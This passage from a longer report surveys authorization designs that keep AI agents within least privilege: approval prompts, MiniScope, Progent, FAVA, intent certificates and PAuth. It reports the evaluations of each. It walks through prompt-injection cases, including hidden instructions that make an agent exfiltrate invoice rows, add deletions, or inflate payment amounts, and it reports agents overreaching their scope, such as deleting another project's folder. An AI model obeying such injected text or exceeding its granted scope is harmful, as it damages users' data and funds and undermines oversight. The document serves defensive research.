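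OAuth scopes can also group operations with very different consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares ways of labeling 120 tools by what they can do, such as sending, spending or deleting. Sorting the tools into read, write and admin access, in the style of OAuth scopes, reproduced the full set of labels chosen by human reviewers for only 16.7% of tools. A language model that read each tool's description matched the reviewers for 72.5%. Many services offer finer OAuth scopes than these three levels, so the comparison makes OAuth look coarser than it often is. But even with a very narrow export scope, an integration that only sometimes needs to export would hold that permission all the time.

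### Shared accounts and borrowed credentials

An agent that serves a whole department often uses a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Wing Security, which sells monitoring for such agents, gives a hypothetical example in an article for The Hacker News. A marketing team's agent has broad access to Databricks, a data platform, so that it can help people in different roles. A new hire with limited permissions asks it to analyze why customers leave, and it gives him details about individual customers that he could not have opened himself. This is the confused deputy again, because the platform checks the agent's permissions instead of the new hire's. It also logs the request under the agent's name, so the log doesn't show who asked.

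An agent can also let its users act with someone else's access. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's maker can connect a tool with her own credentials, which the agent then uses for everyone. Microsoft warns that this can expose too much data or too many capabilities, and it lets administrators control the practice. It recommends the maker's credentials for low-risk uses, such as fetching a weather forecast, and the user's own credentials where access depends on who is asking.

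If the agent used each user's own credentials, the new hire could see no more through it than he can see directly. But the agent's access would still not be limited to what the task needs. The user who wants the weekly digest can read every customer record, so the agent could read them all too.

### How a read-only agent acquires write access

Organizations also widen an agent's role after deployment. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only requires reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. In other cases, a team makes an agent an owner or administrator to get a pilot working and never reduces its access. Microsoft adds that temporary access with no expiry mechanism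 becomes permanent in practice.

Access tends to grow because people complain when a missing permission stops work, but not when a permission is unnecessary. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells products for containing cyberattacks, says that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." The article reports on a survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers to name their two main controls for AI. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by about a quarter, though some of the others may do so without ranking it in their top two. The article names no sponsor for the survey.

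Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and building roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing. The agent normally has a minimal role and receives a stronger one only while a workflow needs it. Significant changes to the workflow require new approval. These measures would have prevented the slow expansion of the "Reader" agent, but a person or system must still decide when a request justifies the stronger role. In many products, the user makes that decision through an approval prompt.

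### What people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt appears after the user has made her request and the agent has chosen a specific call. It can in principle be more precise than a role or an OAuth scope, because the user knows what she asked for when she decides, but she may not read it. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer).

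Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

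The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with auto mode, in which a model reviews each call. It reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Approval fatigue is only part of the problem with prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve every action saw only 18 prompts, yet they approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful, while 12 let it read recent bank transactions. Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically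 and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. That group approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 (including some of the same reports), the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

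Even if an approval prompt describes a call completely, a person who sees one call at a time can miss a harmful combination of calls, just as software can. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

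Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
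| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of reorganizing it is uncertain, because the estimated reduction is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the simplest one. Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and real users are probably less alert because they see dangerous requests far less often.

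The usual alternative to approval prompts is to let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to do this, a sandbox that needs configuring for each new capability and a setting that turns off all permission checks, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control. With Claude's email tool set to "Needs approval", the chatbot still created a draft without asking, and users could only prevent this by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder after granting it, and old sessions kept their permissions when reopened.

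Anthropic's figures suggest that people think about some of Claude Code's questions before answering. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users who reject a plan have probably read it, even if they only want a different approach and don't consider the plan dangerous.

### Fewer and better questions

ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, uses prompts that let the user choose how much to allow. For an email with an attachment, for example, the options specify which files the agent may attach and who may receive them.

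To decide whether a new call needs a prompt, ConLeash compares it with earlier approvals on the four properties it records. If a call has source *i*, destination *o*, sensitivity *s* and effects *E*, and an approval has *i*′, *o*′, *s*′ and *E*′, the approval covers the call when

*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *s* ⊑ *s*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

Here ⊑ means "falls within". A file falls within its folder, and a read-only call falls within an approval to read and write. The call must pass all four comparisons, so permission to read a folder doesn't allow the agent to delete it. If several rules cover the call, the most specific one applies. If the most specific rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user.

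In Li and colleagues' user study, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, about three and a half times as often as with ordinary prompts. Each of these approvals covered much less than a lasting approval from an ordinary prompt, so the higher rate did not necessarily mean more privilege creep. Narrow approvals also limit the damage from a careless click, and only 3 of the 16 participants said they normally read prompts carefully.

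Users can also write bans in plain language, such as never sending files from outside a project folder to external recipients. No approval can override a ban, so bans set a partial ceiling on the agent's permissions. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

Li and colleagues also ran their 50 recorded sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, which caught 6 of the 291 calls that went beyond the user's earlier consent. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 89%, because Anthropic tested obviously dangerous commands and had strengthened auto mode in the meantime, while most of the calls in Li and colleagues' test were ordinary operations in the wrong place. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another project. A reviewer that looks for dangerous commands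 can let through a call that looks harmless but is outside the agent's scope.

### What static permissions do well

Before an agent starts work, an administrator who sets static permissions can list everything it could do, and the list remains accurate whatever the model decides. Checking a call against these permissions is quick because it doesn't require a model to interpret the request or a user to answer a prompt. Static permissions are also easy to audit and revoke, as long as each agent has its own account.

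Static permissions are too coarse when one agent handles many different tasks, because the administrator has to grant the permissions for all of them at once. They can be enough for an agent with only one task. If an agent only produces the weekly digest, for example, an administrator can permanently allow it to read that week's tickets and send one message to the manager.

For such agents, Zhu and Wang keep static permissions as the ceiling. If *u* is the user's request and *a* is the integration, the rule is

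session scope(*u*) ⪯ static permissions(*a*)

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The request can narrow what the agent may do but never widen it. If the software mistakes a request for a summary for a request to export, the agent can export records only if the organization had already granted it that permission.

Roles and OAuth scopes limit an agent's access even when the request is misinterpreted, but keeping the agent within what the user asked for requires interpreting the request correctly. Narrowing roles and OAuth scopes is still worthwhile when another layer chooses the scope for each session, because tighter limits reduce the harm from that layer's mistakes.

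## How can a session's scope be worked out before the agent acts?

If static permissions set the upper limit, the software still has to choose the smaller scope that each request justifies. It is safest to do this before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. When the user asks for her weekly digest, the software has her message, her identity and the list of available tools, and the model has not yet read any support tickets. If the software derives the scope from that information alone, an instruction hidden in a ticket comes too late to change it.

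The software must strictly limit what counts as trusted input. Zhu and Wang allow only the user's authenticated message and trusted details about it, such as who sent it, to justify authority. Attachments, web pages, tool results, stored memories and the agent's own earlier answers may inform its plan but cannot add to its scope. Text pasted into the user's message is harder to handle, because the software has to distinguish it from the user's own words.

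The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a system has to apply least privilege: which tools the model sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the call may contain, how much data comes back, and how much authority a second agent receives. Controlling only the list of tools requires little information about the request, but controlling arguments requires knowing which tickets the user meant and who her manager is.

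### MiniScope: the smallest set of OAuth scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The services' documentation lists which OAuth scopes allow each operation. If one OAuth scope allows every operation that another allows, MiniScope places it above the other in a hierarchy.

The agent submits a plan, which is a list of intended tool calls, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them all. Choosing the narrowest OAuth scope for each call separately doesn't always work, because several may allow the same operation. This is true of 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Suppose a plan has to search tickets and read their comments, and the ticket system offers these OAuth scopes:

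| OAuth scope | Operations it allows |
|---|---|
| "search" | Search tickets, search customers, search articles |
| "comments" | Read comments, export comments, subscribe to comments |
| "tickets:read" | Search tickets, read comments, open a ticket, list attachments |

The narrowest choice for each call gives "search" and "comments", which together allow six operations. "tickets:read" covers both calls and allows only four. MiniScope finds such solutions with an integer program, a standard method for optimizing yes-or-no choices:

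minimize Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with at least one *x*ᵥ = 1 among the OAuth scopes that allow each planned call

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver selects OAuth scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost is based on the number of operations that *v* allows. This is a crude measure of risk, since an OAuth scope that allows ten ways of reading a calendar has a higher cost than one that only allows deleting it, but developers can substitute another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost solution is unique.

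The user then sees the selected OAuth scopes and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against what the user approved. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the session's grants.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same plans and documentation, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. They treated the solver's answer as correct. Proprietary models matched it in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. For tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time.

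The solver also found excess permissions in six of the nine ChatGPT and Claude connector configurations that Zhu and colleagues report. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have covered the tools it offered. Its interface advertised read-only features, but the permissions allowed it to modify and delete email.

However, the solver minimizes permissions for a plan that comes from the agent. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to add a deletion to the plan. The agent adds it, and MiniScope correctly calculates that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The user has to notice that this is more than her request needed. So although MiniScope derives the first scope from the request, it depends on an approval prompt after the agent has read outside content. In a simulation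 of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

MiniScope also doesn't restrict arguments, so an OAuth scope for sending email covers messages to anyone. Zhu and colleagues suggest limits on recipients as an extension but leave them out of the basic design because more detailed prompts could tire users.

### Progent: policies for tools and their arguments

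Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, express the scope as a list of policies that can restrict arguments. These two would be enough for the weekly digest:

`allow search_tickets when { since == "2026-09-28" }`

`allow send_email when { recipient == "manager@example.com" }`

When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the policies for that tool in order of priority, with "forbid" before "allow" if priorities are equal. The first policy whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If none applies, Progent blocks the call, so an agent with only these two policies cannot open a customer record. By default, the agent receives a message explaining the refusal and can try another way to finish the task.

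People write general policies, such as a ban on deleting a database. Shi and colleagues use a language model to write task-specific policies from the user's request and the tool definitions before the agent starts. On AgentDojo, a suite of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time without a defense and 3.8% of the time with these initial policies.

Progent can also revise the task's policies as the agent works, which reduced the attack success rate to 2.2%. Before seeing the result of a tool call, a model decides whether it might contain information that matters to the policies. If so, the model reads the result and can narrow or widen the policies. Hostile text in the result can therefore reach the model that sets the scope. When Shi and colleagues aimed attacks at the revision step, the success rate rose to 4.0%, slightly above the 3.8% for policies that never changed.

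Policies are enforced exactly whether a person or a model writes them, but a model may write the wrong ones. On another benchmark, ASB, hand-written policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to zero, while the fully automatic version reduced it to 7.3%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that using a model to write policies gives up the security guarantee.

Even a correct policy can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a call may remain permitted after the evidence for it is out of date. For example, the digest policy would still allow a message to the manager's address if she had changed jobs that morning.

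### FAVA: from a task to a graph that software can check

Some limits depend on the order of events. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public repositories. In 90% of the projects, these files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running tests, and in over 40% they contained nested or conditional rules. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied stored approvals.)

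FAVA turns such instructions into constraints for a solver:

1. A language model extracts the task's purpose, protected data, actions, obligations and destinations, and links each to supporting text.
2. Ordinary software converts the result into a graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and the arrows show how information moves and what must happen first.
3. A solver looks for permissions that let the proposed call go ahead without breaking a rule. It returns either those permissions or the path that breaks the rule.
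4. A gateway allows or blocks the call.

Two rules in this form are:

for every node *v*: not (*H*[*v*, secret] and *A*[*v*, send])

*A*[*v*, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests passed, *v*)

*H* means that a label has reached a node, and *A* means that the node has a permission. The first rule prevents a node from sending over the network if secret data has reached it. The second permits a commit only after the agent has passed its tests. FAVA adds events to the graph during the run and checks again before each call that has an effect. If the solver finds no violation but the extracted record still describes the task as sensitive or ambiguous, the gateway blocks the call without asking anyone.

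Zhang and colleagues report that FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 test cases. Most of those cases called for a refusal, so a useful comparison is a gateway that blocks everything. The last column below is calculated from their counts:

| Test set | Cases to block | Harmless cases | Harmless cases FAVA allowed | Correct decisions by FAVA | Correct decisions if everything is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
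| OctoBench | 201 | 16 | 1 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 303 | 56 | 2 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 | 76 | 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 638 | 163 | 94 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, FAVA allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases and did no better than a gateway that refuses every call. Its advantage comes from the ActPlane sets. In the larger one, the benchmark supplies evidence, which FAVA then attaches to the calls that break a rule, so the perfect score reflects the solver more than how well FAVA interprets requests.

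Zhang and colleagues trace the errors to the extraction step. In one case, an apology quoted an offensive remark that the user had supplied, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In another, the model missed a repository's rules about tests, so the solver had no constraint to apply. The solver took a median of under a millisecond per check, while the initial processing took 18.9 seconds on average.

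In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes basing more of the decision on rules that people set beforehand. A role sets the maximum scope, a classifier narrows it for the task, and a policy rules out dangerous combinations. A company could use the policy to keep customer records and unrestricted email out of the same scope, even if the classifier selected both.

### What an intent certificate contains

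Zhu and Wang put the scope in a separate record, which they call an intent certificate. A gateway in front of the tools issues the certificate based on the user's message and uses it for a short time to limit what the agent can do. The certificate records how the software interpreted the request, which may not be what the user wanted.

Their scheme sorts requests into classes such as read, summarize, create, update, delete and export. "Send" belongs to export, a high-risk class that requires review. The weekly digest therefore combines low-risk reading with high-risk sending. Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step of a compound request, because a single one would let the agent export data while it was still reading tickets. Their template, adapted to the digest, gives these two certificates:

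| Field | Certificate for reading | Certificate for sending |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash (a fingerprint of the text) | Computed from the user's message | Same |
| Bound to | This user, application, key, workspace, session and message | Same |
| Versions | Current static policy, tool registry and hashing rules | Same |
| Allowed classes | Read, summarize | Export |
| Denied classes | Create, update, delete, export, admin | Create, update, delete, admin |
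| Resource bounds | Tickets from September 28 to October 2, 2026 | The manager's address |
| Effect bounds | No changes, no export | One message, no attachments |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Most permissive outcome | Execute | Ask the user to confirm |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | Five minutes after issue, or once the message is sent |
| Classifier | Rules combined with a model | Same |
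| Audit digest | Hash that links the certificate to the log | Same |

The user didn't type her manager's address, so the gateway has to look it up in a trusted directory. If it took the address from a ticket, whoever wrote the ticket could choose the recipient.

The gateway can issue both certificates before the agent opens a ticket, because the user has already named the recipient and purpose. But under these classes, she would still have to confirm the email before it was sent. To run the digest unattended, a company would need a lower-risk class for short messages to colleagues. Zhu and Wang allow deployments to add such subtypes.

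### The filtered tool list and the payload check

The gateway first lists the tools that static permissions allow, then removes those that the certificate doesn't justify. While the agent is reading tickets, the gateway therefore shows the model no tool for sending email or opening customer records. The certificate can't add tools to the list.

A visible tool can still do harm if the model puts the wrong values in a call. The gateway therefore checks the payload, meaning the arguments of the call, and estimates the effect. For a tool *t*, payload *x* and estimated effect *e*, a call is consistent with the certificate if

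Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺, Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅, *R*(*x*) and *E*(*e*)

*I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the allowed and denied classes, and *R* and *E* test whether a call stays within the resource and effect bounds. If a hidden instruction makes the model address the digest to an outsider, the call passes the class tests because sending is allowed, but fails *R* because the address is wrong.

Zhu and Wang tested the two controls separately in a small simulation with seven attacks or ambiguous requests. The filtered list alone let two unsafe actions execute, while the payload check alone let none. Filtering is still useful because it hides unnecessary high-risk tools from the model, so an attacker has fewer to exploit.

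The gateway can execute a consistent call, ask for confirmation, calculate the call's impact first (a preflight), or save it as a draft for review. It denies an inconsistent call or asks the user to clarify, and it also asks when confidence is low. If a certificate is missing or has expired, the agent gets only the tools it needs to ask for clarification, rather than its full static permissions.

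### What is guaranteed if the certificate is wrong?

A call can go ahead only if it passes three tests at once:

allowed by static permissions **and** valid certificate **and** consistent with the certificate

The first test doesn't depend on how the software interprets the request, so even a wrong certificate can't give the agent permissions beyond its static ones. Zhu and Wang prove this from the way the gateway combines the tests, assuming that every call goes through the gateway and that nobody has tampered with it.

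Two further conditions must hold to keep the agent within the request. Each field of the certificate must be at least as narrow as what the user asked for, and a call's real effect must not exceed the gateway's estimate. The second condition would fail if, for example, a tool described as archiving a ticket also emailed everyone who had commented on it. The gateway would approve the call based on an estimate that left out the emails.

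The other designs have similar limitations. MiniScope can guarantee that calls stay within the OAuth scopes the user approved, Progent that they comply with the written policies, and FAVA that they break no rule in its graph. None of them guarantees that the approved scopes, written policies or extracted rules match what the user asked for.

### No unsafe executions, but little finished work

Zhu and Wang measured that step by having three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, each write certificates for 55 synthetic requests. The models identified the right classes of action for 73–85% of the requests but the right resource bounds for only 18–58%. For instance, a certificate might correctly allow reading tickets but omit the limit to a particular week.

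In a full test, the same models wrote certificates and planned tool calls for 34 synthetic tasks, three times each. Of the 306 runs, 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests and 108 were harmless:

| Model | Unsafe actions executed | Unsafe drafts accepted | Harmless tasks completed without review | Harmless tasks that produced a reviewable draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 24.2% | 0% | 25% |
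| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 9.1% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0% | 27.3% | 0% | 25% |

The zero in the first column is less impressive because the system also completed none of the harmless tasks without review. Malformed calls accounted for 67 of the 108 harmless runs. The zero may also not be due to the certificates, since the underlying gateway already turned risky actions into drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, the gateway executed nothing unsafe even without certificates. Zhu and Wang did not repeat the full test without certificates, so the certificates' effect on real models' actions is unknown.

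The system accepted 40 unsafe drafts. In 24 of them, an attack had increased an amount and the certificate lacked an adequate limit. In one example in the paper, a user asks for an entry of 23.50, so a call for 2,350 should fail the payload check. But the gateway can enforce the limit only if the certificate contains it. In the other 16 drafts, a deceptive tool description presented a deletion as the creation of a record.

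None of the drafts took effect, but Zhu and Wang count them as accepted authority because they remain in the system, take up reviewers' time and may mislead those reviewers. Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve unsafe requests, so the risk of misleading reviewers is considerable.

Zhu and Wang then tested whether stricter handling of bounds would have rejected the drafts. They standardized the various names that models used for the same limit, such as "limit" and "itemLimit", and rescored the recorded runs:

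| Treatment of certificates | Unsafe drafts (of 198 runs) | Drafts for harmless tasks (of 108 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| As the models wrote them | 40 | 36 |
| Strict check of bounds | 15 | 15 |
| Strict check plus standardized bounds at the gateway | 0 | 15 |

Removing the unsafe drafts also eliminated 21 of the 36 useful ones. The actual loss may differ, since Zhu and Wang wrote the rules after examining these failures and didn't run the models again. In a live system, a model could correct a rejected call and recover some of the lost work, but an attacker could also try something the rules don't cover.

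A second test with 12 tasks, modeled on four existing benchmarks, produced similar results. The gateway stopped all 6 runs with prompt injections but accepted drafts in all 3 runs with inflated amounts. Certificates seem better at ruling out kinds of action the user never requested than at catching a wrong detail in a requested action.

### Vague requests, late discoveries and wrong certificates

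A user who writes "Tidy up my support tickets" could mean sorting them, merging duplicates or deleting old ones. An intent gateway should ask which she means, while FAVA would probably block the task. MiniScope would let the agent choose a plan and then show her the OAuth scopes for it, which may not show how many tickets the agent intends to delete. A question before work starts is easier to answer than a permission prompt later, because she only has to explain what she wants.

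An agent that asks too many questions would be tiresome, though. In the 176-task test, certificates written by the researchers led to clarifying questions on 14 of the 102 harmless tasks, compared with 2 for certificates from a rule-based classifier. Zhu and Wang warn that the lower number may simply mean the classifier was less careful. Finer control makes ambiguity a bigger problem, including for PAuth, the design in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) that authorizes exact operations instead of whole tools.

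An agent may also discover a need that nobody could have specified at the start. Sometimes only a value is missing. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple, and the agent has to look up the account number. A developer can decide in advance that payments may go only to accounts returned by a trusted lookup tool. The agent gets the account number later, but the rule for accepting it doesn't depend on text from an outsider.

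A new operation is harder to allow for. Suppose the user asks the agent to find duplicate tickets, show them to her and delete the one she chooses. The gateway can issue a certificate for reading immediately and another for deletion when she picks a ticket. Her reply then authorizes the deletion of only that ticket. If she is away, the agent has to wait or leave the ticket undeleted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, which conflicts with keeping a scope fixed for the whole session.

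Users will complain about a certificate that is too narrow but rarely notice one that is too broad, so operators who respond to complaints will tend to broaden certificates, much as they widen roles.

Zhu and Wang describe a "shadow" mode in which the gateway issues certificates without enforcing them and records what it would have blocked. This would reveal many certificates that are too narrow. To find the ones that are too broad, someone has to decide independently what each request justified and compare that with the certificate. In their tests, Zhu and Wang wrote both the tasks and the correct certificates, so they have not yet made that comparison with independent judges.

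A certificate that is right for one session can also be wrong for the next. The design ties each certificate to a session, but the prototype ties it only to the user, the application and its key, along with an expiry time. The prototype therefore has no session identifier it could use to reject an unexpired certificate in another of the same user's sessions.

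## Can authorization cover exact actions rather than whole tools?

A policy or certificate can specify the recipient of a payment in advance, but sometimes nobody knows the right amount yet. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, the agent has to look up the balance before it can calculate the payment. A $500 limit would allow the correct payment, but it would also allow many incorrect ones.

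Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PAuth*, propose that a service should accept only the exact calls that the user's task implies, including values that the agent obtains along the way. (The revised version of the paper has the title *Beyond OAuth*.)

### Why finer OAuth scopes don't close the gap

A tool call consists of an operator, such as "transfer", and its operands, such as the sender, recipient and amount. An OAuth scope normally covers only the operator, so a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob has to let it send any amount to anyone. Sharma and colleagues argue that this mattered less when people used OAuth mainly to log in to websites and share data, and did their banking themselves.

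A bank could offer separate OAuth scopes for small and large transfers, but the number of scopes grows quickly. If it divides each of *n* operands into *k* groups, it needs

*kⁿ*

scopes to cover every combination. Three operands with ten groups each already require 1,000, and a scope for transfers between $100 and $200 still doesn't single out $100. Nor can any fixed range express "a quarter of my balance".

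### What Rich Authorization Requests add

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extends OAuth so that a request can include exact values. It defines a field called `authorization_details`, which holds structured descriptions of what the application wants to do. In one example, an application asks to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A and gives the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and asks for consent, and the payment service then helps enforce them.

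The format also allows finer combinations of permissions than a list of OAuth scopes. A single description that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" grants all four combinations, but two separate descriptions can limit the application to reading contacts and writing photos. The user can also fill in some values while giving consent, such as which of her bank accounts the application may see.

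This isn't enough for the credit card payment. The agent would have to read the balance, work out the amount and then request authorization for $100. The request would be precise, but the user would have to check that $100 is a quarter of the balance, because the request doesn't connect the two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that in a task with several steps, the extension amounts to asking the user to confirm every call.

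They also object that these requests still produce bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. This objection is weaker, because another OAuth extension, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) combined DPoP with tokens limited to particular actions and resources. Its implementation gave the right answer in all eight prepared cases, including a stolen token and a replayed request. The researchers wrote each task's permissions by hand, so the test shows that a service can enforce exact limits, but not that software can derive them.

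An agent that works with many services also faces a practical difficulty, because each service defines its own request types, and Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes a way for applications to discover how a service describes its types, which developers currently have to arrange separately. An application can request a token with fewer rights than the user approved, but this doesn't reduce or revoke her original approval.

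### How PAuth checks a payment

In PAuth, the user approves the task and each service works out which calls to expect. Sharma and colleagues use this request as their example: "Please pay a quarter of my Citi credit card balance using my Chase account." If the balance is $400, the payment goes through as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent can't alter it, and the agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
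2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts a description of each call that the bank should expect, called a slice. Chase's slice is `Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID) / 4)`.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns an envelope, which is a record that contains the value 400, the expression `Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)` that produced it, and Citi's signature.
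4. The agent divides by four and asks Chase to transfer $100 to Citi. It attaches Citi's envelope and the expression for the amount.
5. Chase verifies the signature, calculates 400 / 4 itself and compares the result with the requested amount. It also checks that the recipient is Citi.

More generally, let *v*ᵢ be the value of operand *i* in a call, *s*ᵢ the expression that the agent supplies for it, and *e*ᵢ the expression in the slice. The service accepts the call if

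*s*ᵢ evaluates to *v*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ matches *e*ᵢ for every *i*, and all the slice's conditions hold

The conditions come from words such as "if" in the task. If the user had asked for the payment only if her balance exceeded $1,000, Chase would first check that condition against the signed balance.

| Call to Chase when the balance is $400 | Result |
|---|---|
| $100 to Citi, with Citi's signed balance | Accepted |
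| $101 to Citi, with Citi's signed balance | Refused, because 400 / 4 is not 101 |
| $100 to another recipient | Refused, because the slice names Citi |
| $100 to Citi, with no signed balance | Refused, because Chase can't trace the amount |

The agent can do the division because Chase repeats the calculation, but it can't make up the balance because it can't forge Citi's signature. If a hidden instruction on a web page led the model to try to send $101, the call would fail, even though an ordinary recipient check and spending limit would allow it. After refusing a call, Chase asks the user about that specific call, such as whether she wants to transfer $101 to Citi.

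The same method can restrict an action to a recipient the user never named. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice requires the agent to look up recent transactions, find an incoming payment of 10.00 and send the same amount to whoever made it. If the agent skips the lookup and chooses an account number itself, the request is refused.

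### 100 tasks and 634 altered calls

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 95 tasks based on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, office and travel suites, and on five shopping tasks they wrote themselves. For each task, they first ran the legitimate calls, then sent altered ones, changing a sensitive value, using a tool the task didn't need or trying to skip a condition. The test didn't require an attack to fool a model, so it measures how well PAuth distinguishes legitimate calls from altered ones, not how often agents make unauthorized calls.

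They ran the tasks in two versions. Many original AgentDojo tasks omit a detail or tell the agent to find it in a file or message, so the researchers rewrote these to include it:

| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Altered calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten where necessary | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

GPT-4.1 did the translation in all reported runs. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also translated parts of the benchmark correctly. Two researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no missing or unnecessary calls. The results were the same when each suite ran as a separate MCP server and exchanged signed envelopes over a network. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model and suite, and each service involved has to pay it.

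The 634 blocked calls are less informative than they look, because once a slice is correct, rejecting any call that differs from it takes only an exact comparison. Translation is the harder step, and it was tested on only 100 tasks, many of them short. Even if these were a random sample of clearly worded tasks, 100 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. Zhu and Wang's models were much less reliable at setting resource bounds for certificates, though stronger models and more explicit wording could both explain PAuth's better result.

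### Does the task say enough?

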